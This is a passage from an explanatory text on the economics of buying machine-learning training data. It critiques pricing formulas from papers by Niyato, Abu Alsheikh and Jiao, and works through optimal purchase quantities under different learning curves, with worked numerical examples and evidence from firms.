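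The proportional rule is harder to defend at low accuracy because it implies that customers pay for guesses. A coin flip classifies tweets as positive or negative correctly half the time, and under the rule it would earn $M/8$. It seems more sensible to assume that customers pay for improvement over guessing, $(q-q_0)/(1-q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the accuracy of a guess. For tweets at 82 percent accuracy, this lowers revenue from $0.205M$ to $0.16M$ but doubles the value of each further percentage point. The proportional rule would then overstate the service's revenue and understate the value of more data.

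### The 2016 formula

The earlier paper by Niyato and colleagues starts from the same assumptions but gets a different revenue. If $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and customers pay up to $\theta q$, then willingness to pay is uniform between 0 and $q$, and the share of customers willing to pay a fee $p_s$ is $(q-p_s)/q$. The paper omits the division by $q$ and uses $q-p_s$. The best fee is still $q/2$, but revenue becomes $Mq^2/4$ instead of $Mq/4$.

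The missing division looks like a mistake. Everyone should subscribe to a free service, but under the 2016 formula only 60 percent of customers do so when its accuracy is 60 percent. The formula would be right if every customer deducted the same sum, $1-q$, from what they would pay for a perfect service. Some customers may do this, but the paper describes customers who don't.

The table compares the two formulas for 1,000 potential customers.

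| Accuracy | Revenue, $Mq/4$ | Revenue, $Mq^2/4$ | One more point, $Mq/4$ | One more point, $Mq^2/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 125 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 225 | 202.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

At 90 percent accuracy the revenues are fairly close, but under the 2016 formula another point of accuracy is worth 1.8 times as much. A provider using that formula would overpay for data at the accuracies where most commercial services operate.

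The squared term also changes the shape of the profit curve. When revenue is $Mq/4$, it flattens along with the learning curve, so profit has a single peak. When revenue is $Mq^2/4$, each point of accuracy is worth more than the last, and at low accuracy this can outweigh the flattening. The second derivative of revenue with respect to data size is

$$\frac M2\left(q'^2+q\,q''\right).$$

For the exponential curve $q=1-\mu e^{-hn}$, the bracket equals $h^2(1-q)(1-2q)$, which is positive when accuracy is below one half. For the fraction curve, it is positive when accuracy is below one third. Profit is convex in these ranges, so a point where the marginal value of data equals its price can be a local minimum of profit instead of a maximum.

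This is why Niyato and colleagues end up with two candidate solutions for the exponential curve and three for the fraction curve, and have to compare the profit at each. They prove optimality for the fee with the data size fixed and for the data size with the fee fixed, but not for both together. With their fraction curve for the support vector machine, 500 customers and a unit price of 5, marginal value equals price at 0.9 units, where the provider loses 3.0, and at 7.8 units, where it makes 12.8. The third candidate is a negative amount of data. A provider that bought data only if the first unit paid for itself would miss the profitable purchase. With $V=M/4$ the problem disappears, because joint concavity holds for any learning curve that rises and flattens.

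### An auction that arrives at the same fee

Jiao and colleagues replace the posted fee with sealed bids and still get half the top valuation. They adapt the optimal auction that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981 to digital goods. Because the provider can copy these goods without limit, it only has to decide which bidders to refuse.

The auction ranks customers by "virtual valuation",

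$$\phi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $v$ is a customer's valuation, $F(v)$ is the share of customers with lower valuations and $f(v)$ is the density of customers at $v$. This is the extra revenue from admitting a customer at $v$, after subtracting what the provider loses because everyone with a higher valuation then pays less too. In the taxi example, valuations are uniform between 0 and $\gamma q$, where $\gamma$ is the most anyone would pay for perfect predictions. That gives $\phi(v)=2v-\gamma q$, which is positive only above $\gamma q/2$. The provider admits those customers, and each pays the lowest bid that would have won, $\gamma q/2$. Revenue is $M\gamma q/4$.

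Bidders have no reason to understate their valuations, because a bid decides only whether they get in and not what they pay. But since copies are unlimited, bidders don't compete with each other, and the auction amounts to a posted price. The bids don't help set the right price, because $F$ goes into the formula before they come in, so the provider still has to find out what customers would pay.

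### How well the survey supports the assumption

Abu Alsheikh and colleagues used Google Surveys to ask 100 people per service an open-ended question about how much they would pay. For the tweet-sorting service, the question was about a wearable device that plays music and suggests activities to suit the user's mood. They then compared several distributions for the answers using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The uniform distribution had the lowest, and therefore best, scores, at 397.5 for the first service and 274.5 for the second.

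This is weak support. The criterion only ranks the distributions being compared, and the three alternatives the paper names (the negative binomial, Poisson and geometric) are models for counts. They don't include a skewed distribution that economists often use for spending, such as the lognormal. Respondents risked no money by answering, and a hundred answers provide little information about the few customers who would pay the most. The question also leaves out accuracy, so the survey cannot test whether willingness to pay is proportional to it.

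Of the two assumptions, proportionality matters more. If every customer pays up to $\theta q$, then for any distribution of $\theta$ the best revenue is $q$ times a constant, and

$$V=M\times\max_t\big[\,t\times\text{share of customers with }\theta\ge t\,\big].$$

A provider can calculate $V$ directly from survey answers without fitting a distribution. Suppose ten people would pay 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 12 for a perfect service. Revenue is highest at a price of 8, which three of them would pay. That brings in 24, so $V$ is 2.4 per potential customer. Assuming a uniform distribution from 0 to 12 would give 3, which is 25 percent too high.

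### Buyers that sell no subscription

Many firms use predictions themselves instead of selling them, and for these firms the simplest way to value accuracy is to assign a fixed sum to each correct answer. If a firm sorts 200,000 customer messages a year and loses 0.40 on each one it misroutes, $V$ is 80,000 a year and a percentage point of accuracy is worth 800 a year. Since the firm buys training data only once, it should add up these yearly amounts over the model's useful life before comparing them with the price. The same goes for income from monthly subscriptions.

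A fixed sum per answer doesn't work when some mistakes cost far more than others. Niyato and colleagues point to research on sensor networks that track intruders, where the value of information is the cost that detection avoids. Fraud detection shows how the money a model saves can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and lose it 500 each, and every false alarm costs 5. A model that never raises an alarm is 99.9 percent accurate but saves nothing, while one that catches 600 frauds and raises 3,000 false alarms is 99.66 percent accurate and saves 285,000. No $V$ makes sense for this buyer, which should plot money saved against data size instead of accuracy.

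*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) studies firms that use data to set their own prices. It gives a general upper limit on what a firm should pay, which is the expected gain in sales revenue over whatever the firm would otherwise do. The costs of the data, computing and any new labelling count against that gain. The cost of labels the firm already owns does not, since it has paid for those either way.

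Forecasts of a quantity, such as next week's demand, need another measure because they are never simply right or wrong. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues measure the value of data by how much it reduces the buyer's uncertainty. The buyer starts with a normally distributed belief about the quantity, with variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is called the precision. Each record is the true value plus normally distributed noise with precision $\tau_r$. After $x$ records the precision is $\tau+\tau_r x$, so the reduction in variance is worth

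$$\alpha\left(\frac1\tau-\frac{1}{\tau+\tau_r x}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the money value of removing one unit of variance. When losses grow with the square of the error, so that being wrong by 20 units costs four times as much as being wrong by 10, $\alpha$ is the cost of one squared unit of error. The formula is also the fraction learning curve with $k=1$ and $g=\tau_r/\tau$, multiplied by $\alpha/\tau$.

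Suppose the initial variance is 100 and the noise variance of each record is 400.

| Records | Remaining variance | Variance removed | Precision gained | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 25 | 75 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| 28 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 0.07 | 2.08 |

The last two columns show other measures that Ray Chaudhury and colleagues consider. Entropy is a logarithmic measure of uncertainty, and it falls by the same amount each time precision doubles. Precision rises by the same amount with every record, so it shows no diminishing returns. The researchers use it anyway because each buyer in their market has a fixed budget and would pick the same records under all three measures. Precision doesn't work for a firm deciding how much to spend, because it makes the twenty-eighth record worth as much as the first, and the firm would buy either everything or nothing.

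### What more data has been worth to firms

Retail forecasting is a natural place to look for the value of accuracy, since large retailers have long sales histories and act on their forecasts. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues studied Amazon's weekly forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history lengthened, with diminishing returns, but adding more products to a category made almost no difference. *TimeHF 2.0* (2026) describes a forecasting model for the Chinese retailer JD.com, trained on 912 billion data points and tested on 200,000 products between January and September 2026. Its main results are gains in accuracy over a baseline model, which don't show how much the last hundred billion data points contributed or what the accuracy was worth.

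The evidence from search engines is better because researchers can follow what users do as the data changes. They usually measure quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches or suggestions that lead to a click. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It tracks 43,991 search terms for a year, all of which Bing had no record of in the preceding year. Click-through rates rose with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches. The paper estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, a small gain for roughly nine times as much data, based on the two firms' shares of US desktop search. It describes this part of the work as more speculative than the rest, because it extrapolates from new search terms and assumes that extra data affects clicks only by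 changing the search results.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and Prüfer ran a more direct test by keeping a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varying only the data. They found that the engine could match Google on some kinds of query, and that its lower overall quality came from rare queries, which made up 74 percent of the traffic in their data. More data on rare queries improved its results. A data collector selling to a small search engine would therefore do better to offer data on rare queries than more data on common ones.

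*Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) reports a field experiment in China that measured what a firm loses when it gives up an outside data source. The firm's app used suggestions from a leading search engine to help complete users' searches. For 108 days, the firm withheld those suggestions from a random group among more than 2.3 million users, and clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent on average. A 10 percent change in those clicks changes clicks on the top search result by 1.85 percent, so clicks on the top result, which are closer to revenue, fell by a little under 1 percent. The firm bought finished suggestions rather than raw records, so this is only an indirect guide to the value of training data.

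Other results are mixed. Lei and colleagues cite a study that found no change in clicks when Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual users' data to 90 days. They cite another in which advertisers on Meta paid more to win each customer after losing data from outside the platform.

*The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) uses the accuracy of US firms' forecasts of their own revenue to infer how much data they hold, and puts its value at about 1.5 percent of US GDP. *The Macroeconomics of Data* (Asriyan and Kohlhas, 2026) finds that US firms' forecasts have become substantially more accurate since the early 2000s. In its model, better information makes firms more productive but also helps them charge different customers different prices. Some of what a firm earns from data is therefore money that its customers would otherwise have kept. These are averages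 for whole economies, so nobody could use them to price a particular dataset.

### Where better accuracy brings in no money

The subscription model assumes that customers know how accurate the service is. Allcott and colleagues tested something close to this by paying Google users to try Bing and, for some of them, reversing the order of Bing's results. The users who saw reversed results rated Bing's quality lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. In their simulation, sharing Google's data with Bing leaves Google's market share unchanged at 88.9 percent, mostly because people who never try Bing don't find out that it has improved. A provider in Bing's position should use a much lower $V$ than a count of potential customers suggests.

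Even when customers use the improved service, the accuracy measure may not reflect the service's value to the business. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarizes lessons from the travel site Booking.com, which judges its models by randomized trials that compare outcomes such as bookings and cancellations. The company has found that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily bring in more business. One likely reason is that a model can already be good enough that correcting its remaining errors wouldn't change what customers do.

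A firm's willingness to pay for data doesn't prove that the data increases its revenue. *The Source of Data Value* (2026) models sellers on an online platform, where a seller may buy data that lowers its revenue because it would lose even more if only a rival had the data.

The most convincing way to estimate $V$ is to run a trial, as Booking.com did. A provider can train one model on half its data and another on all of it, give each to a random group of customers, and compare revenue. The trial has to run long enough, though. In the Chinese search experiment, the loss of clicks was 8.1 to 9 percent in the first three weeks but only 3.6 to 4.5 percent in the last few, apparently because the firm's own data built up and replaced what it had given up. A three-week trial would have overstated the value of the outside source by a factor of about two.

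## How much training data to buy at a given price

Once the provider has a learning curve and a value of accuracy, it can turn the collector's unit price into a quantity. Buying $n$ units at a price of $c$ leaves a profit of

$$\pi(n)=V\,q(n)-c\,n.$$

The marginal value of data, $Vq'(n)$, shrinks as the purchase grows, while each unit still costs $c$. The provider should therefore keep buying until

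$$V\,q'(n)=c.$$

If even the first unit would add less than its price, no positive quantity solves this equation and the provider should buy nothing.

The equation gives the best quantity, $n^*$, for a provider that has decided to buy. To decide whether to buy at all, the provider has to compare its total profit, $\pi(n^*)$, with its outside option. This comparison should include one-off costs, such as lawyers' fees or a month of an engineer's time. These costs don't change the value of the next unit, so they don't affect $n^*$, but they can turn the deal into a loss.

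The rule is older than the research on data markets. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* (Turney) says that to apply it, the buyer needs to know the learning curve, the number of predictions the model will make over its life, the cost of a wrong prediction and the cost of each training record. $V$ is the number of predictions times the cost of a wrong one. Turney also considers models that keep learning after launch. Their error falls as they see new cases, so the provider only has to buy enough data to make the model reliable enough to launch.

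### Solving for the quantity

Each family of learning curve gives a formula for $n^*$.

| Curve | Best quantity $n^*$ | Spending on data, $c\,n^*$ | If the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $a_1-a_2e^{-a_3n}$ | $\dfrac{1}{a_3}\ln\dfrac{Va_2a_3}{c}$ | $\dfrac{c}{a_3}\ln\dfrac{Va_2a_3}{c}$ | $n^*$ falls by $\ln 2/a_3$ units |
| Logarithmic, $a+b\ln n$ | $\dfrac{Vb}{c}$ | $Vb$ | $n^*$ halves |
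| Power law, $Z-An^{-B}$ | $\left(\dfrac{VAB}{c}\right)^{1/(1+B)}$ | $B\,V\,(Z-q)$ | $n^*$ shrinks by a factor of $2^{1/(1+B)}$ |

The exponential curve has slope $a_2a_3e^{-a_3n}$. Setting $V$ times this slope equal to $c$ and taking logarithms gives the first formula. Substituting this formula into the curve gives an accuracy of $a_1-c/(Va_3)$, so the provider stops short of the ceiling $a_1$ by an amount that rises with the price and falls with the value of accuracy and the speed of learning.

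The logarithmic curve has a slope of $b/n$, so the buyer always spends $Vb$ on data, whatever the collector charges, as long as the collector has enough data to sell.

When accuracy follows a power law, the provider spends $B$ times as much on data as the revenue it loses because accuracy is below the ceiling. The hand-fitted curve from the earlier example is $q(n)=0.78-0.18\,n^{-0.585}$, with $n$ in hundreds of records. If $V$ is 10,000 and a hundred records cost 10, then $n^*$ is 18.9, or about 1,890 records. Doubling the price would cut the purchase by about 35 percent.

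### The text-sorting service

Abu Alsheikh and colleagues work through a full example using their service that sorts messages by topic. The service has 50 potential customers, so $V$ is 12.5, and one percent of the 20 Newsgroups dataset costs 0.1. The learning curve is $0.884-0.59e^{-0.114n}$.

1. The first unit is worth $12.5\times0.59\times0.114=0.84$, or 8.4 times its price.
2. The best quantity is $\ln(8.41)/0.114=18.68$ units, about 3,500 posts.
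3. Accuracy at that size is 81.4 percent, so the best fee is half of that, 0.41.
4. Half the customers subscribe and pay 10.17 in total. The data costs 1.87, which leaves a profit of 8.31.

The answer also holds for whole units. The nineteenth unit adds 0.102 to revenue and the twentieth adds 0.091, so a provider that can't split a unit should stop at nineteen.

The table shows how the provider's decision changes with the price of data.

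| Unit price | Units bought | Accuracy | Fee | Spending on data | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.8 | 84.9% | 0.42 | 1.24 | 9.37 |
| 0.10 | 18.7 | 81.4% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 8.31 |
| 0.20 | 12.6 | 74.4% | 0.37 | 2.52 | 6.78 |
| 0.40 | 6.5 | 60.3% | 0.30 | 2.61 | 4.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 32.3% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 3.68 |
| above 0.84 | 0 | 29.4% | 0.15 | 0 | 3.68 |

Each doubling of the price reduces the purchase by 6.1 units until it reaches zero. At prices above 0.84, the formula gives a negative quantity. Since the provider can't buy a negative amount, it buys nothing, and the fitted curve still gives it a profit of about 3.68. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues misread their own formula when they write that such prices lead to a negative profit.

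The 3.68 figure is doubtful because it depends on the curve's unrealistic accuracy at zero data. A service that could only guess would earn about 0.63. Its first unit of data would raise accuracy to about 36 percent and be worth about 3.84, so it should buy a unit at prices far above 0.84. The price at which demand disappears therefore depends on the part of the curve near zero data, which nobody measured.

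The best quantity of data depends only on the ratio of $V$ to $c$, so doubling the number of customers adds 6.1 units, the same as halving the price. With fewer than six customers, the provider buys none. With 500 customers instead of 50, it buys 38.9 units, only about twice as much. The fee rises from 0.41 to 0.44 and can never pass 0.442. The paper attributes this rise to stronger demand, but in this model the fee is always half the accuracy, so it rises only because the service gets more accurate.

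### Why better data can mean a smaller purchase

Abu Alsheikh and colleagues also vary $a_3$, the speed at which the model learns from each unit, and treat it as a measure of data quality. As $a_3$ increases, the quantity bought rises and then falls.

| Speed of learning, $a_3$ | Units bought | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0136 | 0 | 29.4% | 3.68 |
| 0.020 | 19.4 | 48.4% | 4.11 |
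| 0.037 | 27.1 | 66.7% | 5.62 |
| 0.114 | 18.7 | 81.4% | 8.31 |
| 0.300 | 10.3 | 85.7% | 9.68 |

The provider buys no data when the model learns so slowly that no unit is worth its price. If the model learns somewhat faster, each unit is worth more, so the provider buys more of them. But a model that learns faster also reaches its accuracy plateau sooner. Past some speed, the provider buys less as learning gets faster, because a few units give it most of the accuracy it wants.

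With $K=Va_2/c$, which is 73.75 here, the optimal purchase is $n^*=\ln(Ka_3)/a_3$. Its derivative with respect to $a_3$ is zero when $\ln(Ka_3)=1$, which gives $a_3=e/K=0.037$ and a peak purchase of $K/e=27.13$ units. At the peak, the provider closes 63 percent of the gap between the starting accuracy and the ceiling.

The decline comes entirely from the shape of the learning curve. The paper says it happens because further quality isn't essential to most customers, but the model has no such threshold, since each customer would pay proportionally more for every point of accuracy. Profit rises with $a_3$ throughout, so the provider always prefers the better data, even where it would buy less of it.

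### The taxi service

For the taxi service of Jiao and colleagues, $V$ is 2,500 and the curve is $0.4944+0.0079\ln n$. At a unit price of 0.5, the logarithmic formula gives

$$n^*=\frac{2{,}500\times0.0079}{0.5}=39.5,$$

so the provider buys 39.5 percent of the data, about 458,500 trips. Accuracy is 52.3 percent, and the provider earns 1,308.6 from drivers and pays 19.75 for the data. It should buy the whole dataset if the price falls below about 0.2. It should also do so at a price of 0.5 if drivers would pay about 2.5 times as much for perfect predictions.

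The quantity hardly affects this provider's profit, though. Buying 10 units instead of 39.5 lowers profit from 1,288.9 to 1,276.5, and buying all 100 lowers it to 1,277.0, a loss of less than 1 percent in either case. Because the curve is so flat, measuring it more precisely would waste money.

Jiao and colleagues assume the provider refuses the data when the price would make its profit negative, but this outside option is also hard to check. By their formula, the provider refuses only at a price of about $10^{28}$ per unit, because it can always buy less data and the accuracy curve still predicts 42 percent accuracy from a single trip.

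### Data already held, budgets and limited supply

A provider that already holds $n_0$ comparable units solves $Vq'(n_0+n)=c$, so it buys $n^*-n_0$ units, or nothing if it already holds more than $n^*$. If the text-sorting provider already held ten units, it would buy 8.7 more at a price of 0.1. Those units would add only 0.61 to its profit, and it would stop buying at a price of 0.27 instead of 0.84.

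*Neither Consent nor Property* found through interviews about Chinese data deals that young companies short of data would pay well for an extra batch, while established firms with large archives would pay little for more of the same. The paper models this by multiplying the value of each new record by $e^{-\rho x}$, where $x$ is the buyer's existing stock and $\rho$ sets how fast the value declines. This factor has the same form as the slope of the exponential learning curve, with $\rho$ in place of $a_3$.

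A provider with a budget smaller than $c\,n^*$ should spend all of it, and one with a larger budget should spend only $c\,n^*$. With a budget of 1, the text-sorting provider buys ten units and reaches 69.5 percent accuracy. The next unit would be worth 0.27 and cost 0.1, so borrowing to buy it would be profitable even at a high interest rate.

The collector may also have less data than the provider wants to buy. The provider then buys all $N$ available units and would pay a premium of up to $Vq'(N)-c$ for one more unit from elsewhere.

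Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a developer that chooses how large a language model to build and how much text to train it on. In their simplified version, quality depends on whichever of the two is scarcer, so once model size is the limit, more text adds nothing unless the model grows too. When the supply of text is limited, the most profitable model size grows almost in proportion to that supply, and the computing cost of training grows roughly with the square of the supply.

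Hao and Merrill assume that the text is free, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the decision that matters to a data seller, namely how much text a developer buys at a given price. A price is easy to add to their framework. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), so each token costs its price plus the cost of that computing. At an illustrative $10^{18}$ operations per dollar, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 0.60 dollars of computing per million tokens. Text priced at 1 dollar per million tokens would therefore cost the developer 1.60 dollars per million in total.

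### Several sources

A provider choosing among several kinds of data makes the most profit when the last dollar spent on each kind it buys adds the same amount of revenue. That amount is one dollar if there is no budget limit, and more if a limit restricts spending. The provider buys none of a kind whose first dollar would add less than this amount.

Suppose one firm runs both the text-sorting service and the tweet-sorting service, each with 50 customers, and buys posts at 0.1 per unit and tweets at 0.05. If both fitted curves are accurate, the first unit of posts returns 8.4 times its price and the first unit of tweets 2.4 times. With no budget limit, the firm buys 18.7 units of posts and 6.3 of tweets. With a budget of 1, it buys only posts, because even the tenth unit of posts returns 2.7 times its price, more than the first unit of tweets. With a budget of 1.5, it buys 13.8 units of posts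 and 2.4 of tweets and earns 19.16 before paying for data. Splitting the budget evenly would earn 18.06.

Selling the two services as a package slightly changes how much data the firm buys. In the bundle that Abu Alsheikh and colleagues analyze, accuracy in text sorting is worth about 13.4 instead of 12.5, and the firm buys 19.3 and 7.0 units of data for the two services.

Tae and Whang apply similar reasoning to groups of customers. In their toy example, a model's loss (a measure of error) is 5 on one group and 3 on another of the same size. The second group's learning curve is nearly flat, so the whole budget goes to the first, whose loss falls to 2. Buying equal amounts for both groups would waste half the money, and buying data for a smaller group until the sizes match works only if the two curves are alike. Their method also tries to keep accuracy similar across groups, so it sometimes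 gives up a little overall accuracy. They let the price per record differ between groups, since records about small groups are often harder to find.

It can be worth buying some data from a cheap source even if it doesn't resemble the provider's customers. In *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) imagine a researcher with 1,000 dollars who wants to estimate the average body mass index of a state where 25 percent of adults are physically active. A rural clinic charges 2 dollars per person, and its patients match the state. An urban clinic charges 1 dollar, but 80 percent of its patients are active. The best plan is to sample 152 people from the urban clinic and 424 from the rural one, then reweight the results to the state's proportions.

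They compare plans by effective sample size, the number of perfectly representative records that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_z t(z)^2/p(z)},$$

where $t(z)$ is group $z$'s share of the target population and $p(z)$ its share of the purchased records. By this formula the urban clinic alone gives 346 effective records for the money, the rural clinic alone gives 500, and the best mix gives 529. Avoiding the cheap and unrepresentative source thus costs only about 6 percent here. The method assumes that the researcher knows the share of each group at each clinic and that active people are alike wherever they are recruited. Harding and colleagues extend it to prediction models, though for those they can prove only that the plan is close to the best one.

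In practice, data sources rarely have separate learning curves, because a record's value depends on what the provider has already bought. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) therefore ranks possible purchases by estimated benefit divided by price, buys from the top of the list, and updates the estimates as labels come in. The paper does not guarantee that this method comes close to the best plan.

Twenty datasets can be combined in more than a million ways, and no marketplace will test them all. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) found that a buyer who knows only how well its model does on each dataset separately can choose almost as well as one who knows the result for every combination.

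The next dollar is sometimes better spent on something other than data. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of machine learning for robots, divides the expected improvement by the full cost of collecting, preparing and learning from the data, and compares the result with other uses of a robot's time, such as calibration or testing. It warns that estimates of improvement can mislead, because an unfamiliar background looks new without teaching the robot anything about physics, and a model may remain uncertain because of sensor noise, which more data won't fix.

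### Buying to reach a target

Some buyers need a minimum accuracy and earn nothing more by exceeding it. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a startup that must reach 95 percent on a standard measure of object detection within five years or lose $1,000,000 in expected profit. Each labelled image costs about $1, and the startup doesn't know how many it needs.

Let $F(n)$ be the probability that $n$ images are enough, $P$ the penalty for missing the target and $n_0$ the images already held. With a single chance to buy, the startup minimizes

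$$c\,(n-n_0)+P\,\big(1-F(n)\big).$$

The minimum lies where $P\,F'(n)=c$. This is the same as the earlier rule, with the penalty replacing $V$ and the probability of success replacing accuracy. The startup buys until the next image would reduce the expected penalty by no more than its price.

Suppose the startup estimates that it needs 100,000 images, and its uncertainty about that number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20,000. Under the rule, it should buy about 149,000 images, which leaves a 0.7 percent chance of failure. With a penalty of 100,000 dollars, the same equation gives about 123,500 images and a 12 percent chance of failure. But those images would cost more than the penalty, so the startup should buy none and accept the loss. As with the profit rule, the startup also needs to compare the equation's solution with buying nothing.

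When there are several chances to buy, the startup pays for a later batch only if the earlier ones fell short. The expected cost of each batch is therefore its price times the probability of needing it. The procedure that Mahmood and colleagues call Learn-Optimize-Collect repeats these steps in every round:

1. Bootstrap the learning curve, as before, to get a probability distribution for the amount of data that reaches the target.
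2. Find the series of purchases over the remaining rounds that has the lowest expected cost, including the penalty.
3. Make only the first purchase, retrain, and stop if the model reaches the target.

They tested it in simulations on six image datasets. The simulated buyer usually started with a tenth of the data and had one, three or five rounds to reach targets of varying difficulty. They compared this buyer with one who fitted a single power law and bought exactly the amount it predicted. The table shows four of the datasets. Overspending is the average excess over the smallest sufficient purchase, counting only runs that reached the target.

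| Dataset | Rounds | Missed target, one power law | Missed target, new method | Overspending, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, more classes) | 1 | 56% | 4% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
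| BDD100K (driving scenes) | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| BDD100K | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |

The gains are large, but the single power law is a weak baseline because it leaves no safety margin. The simulated penalty for missing a target was usually ten million times the price of an image, which strongly favored overbuying. Even so, the method missed three in ten targets on CIFAR-10 after five rounds.

The method is less reliable when extended to two kinds of data. In one test, labelled driving images cost 200 times as much as unlabelled ones. With one round, the method missed the target 44 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the power law, but its successful runs cost about eight times the minimum. Five rounds reduced the misses to 2 percent and the cost to about three times the minimum. With one kind of data, a single round of the new method missed fewer targets than five rounds of the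 power law on five of the six datasets, but with two kinds, five rounds of the power law did better in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and prices.

### Buying in stages

Staged buying also helps a provider that only wants the highest profit. Suppose the text-sorting provider thinks it equally likely that the posts on offer follow the fitted curve or that they improve the model's accuracy much more slowly, with $a_3$ at 0.01. At a price of 0.1, the slower posts aren't worth buying at all.

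If the provider has to buy everything at once, its best compromise is about 16 units, for an average profit of 5.71. If it can buy three units first, it will see an accuracy of about 46 percent with the good data and 31 percent with the slow data. It can then increase its purchase to 18.7 units if the data is good, or stop if it is slow. This raises the average profit to 5.95, a gain of only 4 percent, which would disappear if the second contract cost more than about 0.47 to arrange.

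Many buyers start with a small dataset and order more only after they have tested whether it is usable, adapted their systems and improved their model. *Neither Consent nor Property* describes this pattern based on a legal scholar's fieldwork between 2022 and 2025, which included interviewing more than 30 people in China's data trade, working at a research institute attached to the Shanghai Data Exchange and advising two AI startups. The evidence comes from interviews, and much of it concerns hospital data. There is no count of how many deals followed the pattern.

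Small trial purchases are less useful for hospital data. Companies building medical AI often need rare cases more than volume, and 10,000 more routine scans may add almost nothing. A small sample is a poor guide to how many rare cases the full archive holds. Buyers therefore often spent a long time persuading one top hospital to share its data, since a single agreement could provide quality, variety and volume. Most of the cost then comes before the first record arrives, so splitting the order saves little.

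A trial can be cheaper when the seller is a marketplace. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) describes free samples, subscriptions that buyers can cancel at any time, and "sandboxes" where buyers can work with the real data but can't copy it.

A provider may also do better buying in batches when conditions change and old data loses its value. In *Buying Data Over Time*, Immorlica, Kash and Lucier (2021) study a buyer who can afford one noisy measurement per period of a quantity that drifts. In each period the buyer either estimates the quantity, with a loss equal to the squared error, or takes a default action with a fixed loss of 0.75. Buying one measurement every period gives an average loss of 0.618. Saving up to buy two every other period gives 0.582, even though the buyer takes the default action half the time.

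Steady buying produces estimates only slightly better than the default, while concentrated buying produces some that are much better. The first bit of accuracy is worth nothing to this buyer because it isn't enough to beat the default, and diminishing returns start only once the estimate is accurate enough to do so. Immorlica and colleagues prove that alternating between buying and saving is the best long-run policy when every measurement costs the same.

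### Common mistakes

Comparing the price with the average value of the data can easily lead a company to buy too much. If the text-sorting service bought the entire dataset, it would use 70 units for training. Those units would support revenue of 11.05, or 0.16 each, which is more than the price of 0.1. But almost every unit after the nineteenth costs more than it adds to revenue, so buying them all would cut profit from 8.31 to 4.05.

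The opposite mistake is to maximize accuracy per dollar. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes maximizing quality divided by total cost and wrongly treats this as equivalent to reaching a target at the lowest cost. When returns diminish from the start, the ratio is highest at the first unit, so the text-sorting provider would stop there and earn 4.37. Fixed costs increase the purchase size that maximizes the ratio, but that size still doesn't depend on how much accuracy is worth.

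Makrehchi's list of costs is more useful. It includes labelling, cleaning, legal compliance, computing, delay and the risk of errors. Many of these grow with every record, and the price in the rule should include all those that do. Suppose the posts cost 0.1 per unit and labelling them costs another 0.2. The best purchase then falls from 18.7 units to 9.0. A provider that overlooked the labelling cost and bought 18.7 units would earn 4.57 instead of 5.71.

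Labelling can easily cost more than the raw data. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that outlining the objects in 100,000 driving images takes 170 to 460 days of continuous work. For language models, the hidden cost is writing the text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to produce the training text would cost orders of magnitude more than everything else in training combined. Developers have mostly collected that text from the web for almost nothing, so a purchase plan based on their past costs would call for far too much text if the writers had to be paid.

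The last mistake is to trust one fitted curve. In the hand-worked example, the best purchase was about 1,890 records under the power law but 6,100 under the logarithmic curve, which also came within a point of every measurement. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* found that no one family of curves is best for every task, but that several together usually bracket the true requirement. A provider can therefore calculate $n^*$ under each plausible curve and buy the smallest amount first, if the seller allows later orders.

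Choosing the wrong curve hurts the provider less than the gap between the two quantities suggests. If the power law is right and the provider buys 6,100 records, it spends 421 more than it should, earns 160 more in revenue, and loses 3.6 percent of its profit. If the logarithmic curve is right and it buys 1,890, it loses 3.7 percent. The losses are small because the extra revenue and the extra cost almost cancel out near the best quantity. The choice of curve matters far more to the collector, which receives 189 in one case and 610 in the other.

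## Buying data for individual predictions

A lender that buys 10,000 old loan files to train a credit model pays for them once, but it has to buy a credit record on every new applicant. Sensor readings used in a forecast and articles that a chatbot looks up to answer a question are also data for individual predictions. The rule for training data alone leaves out the cost of such data, which can be most of the bill for a service that makes many predictions.

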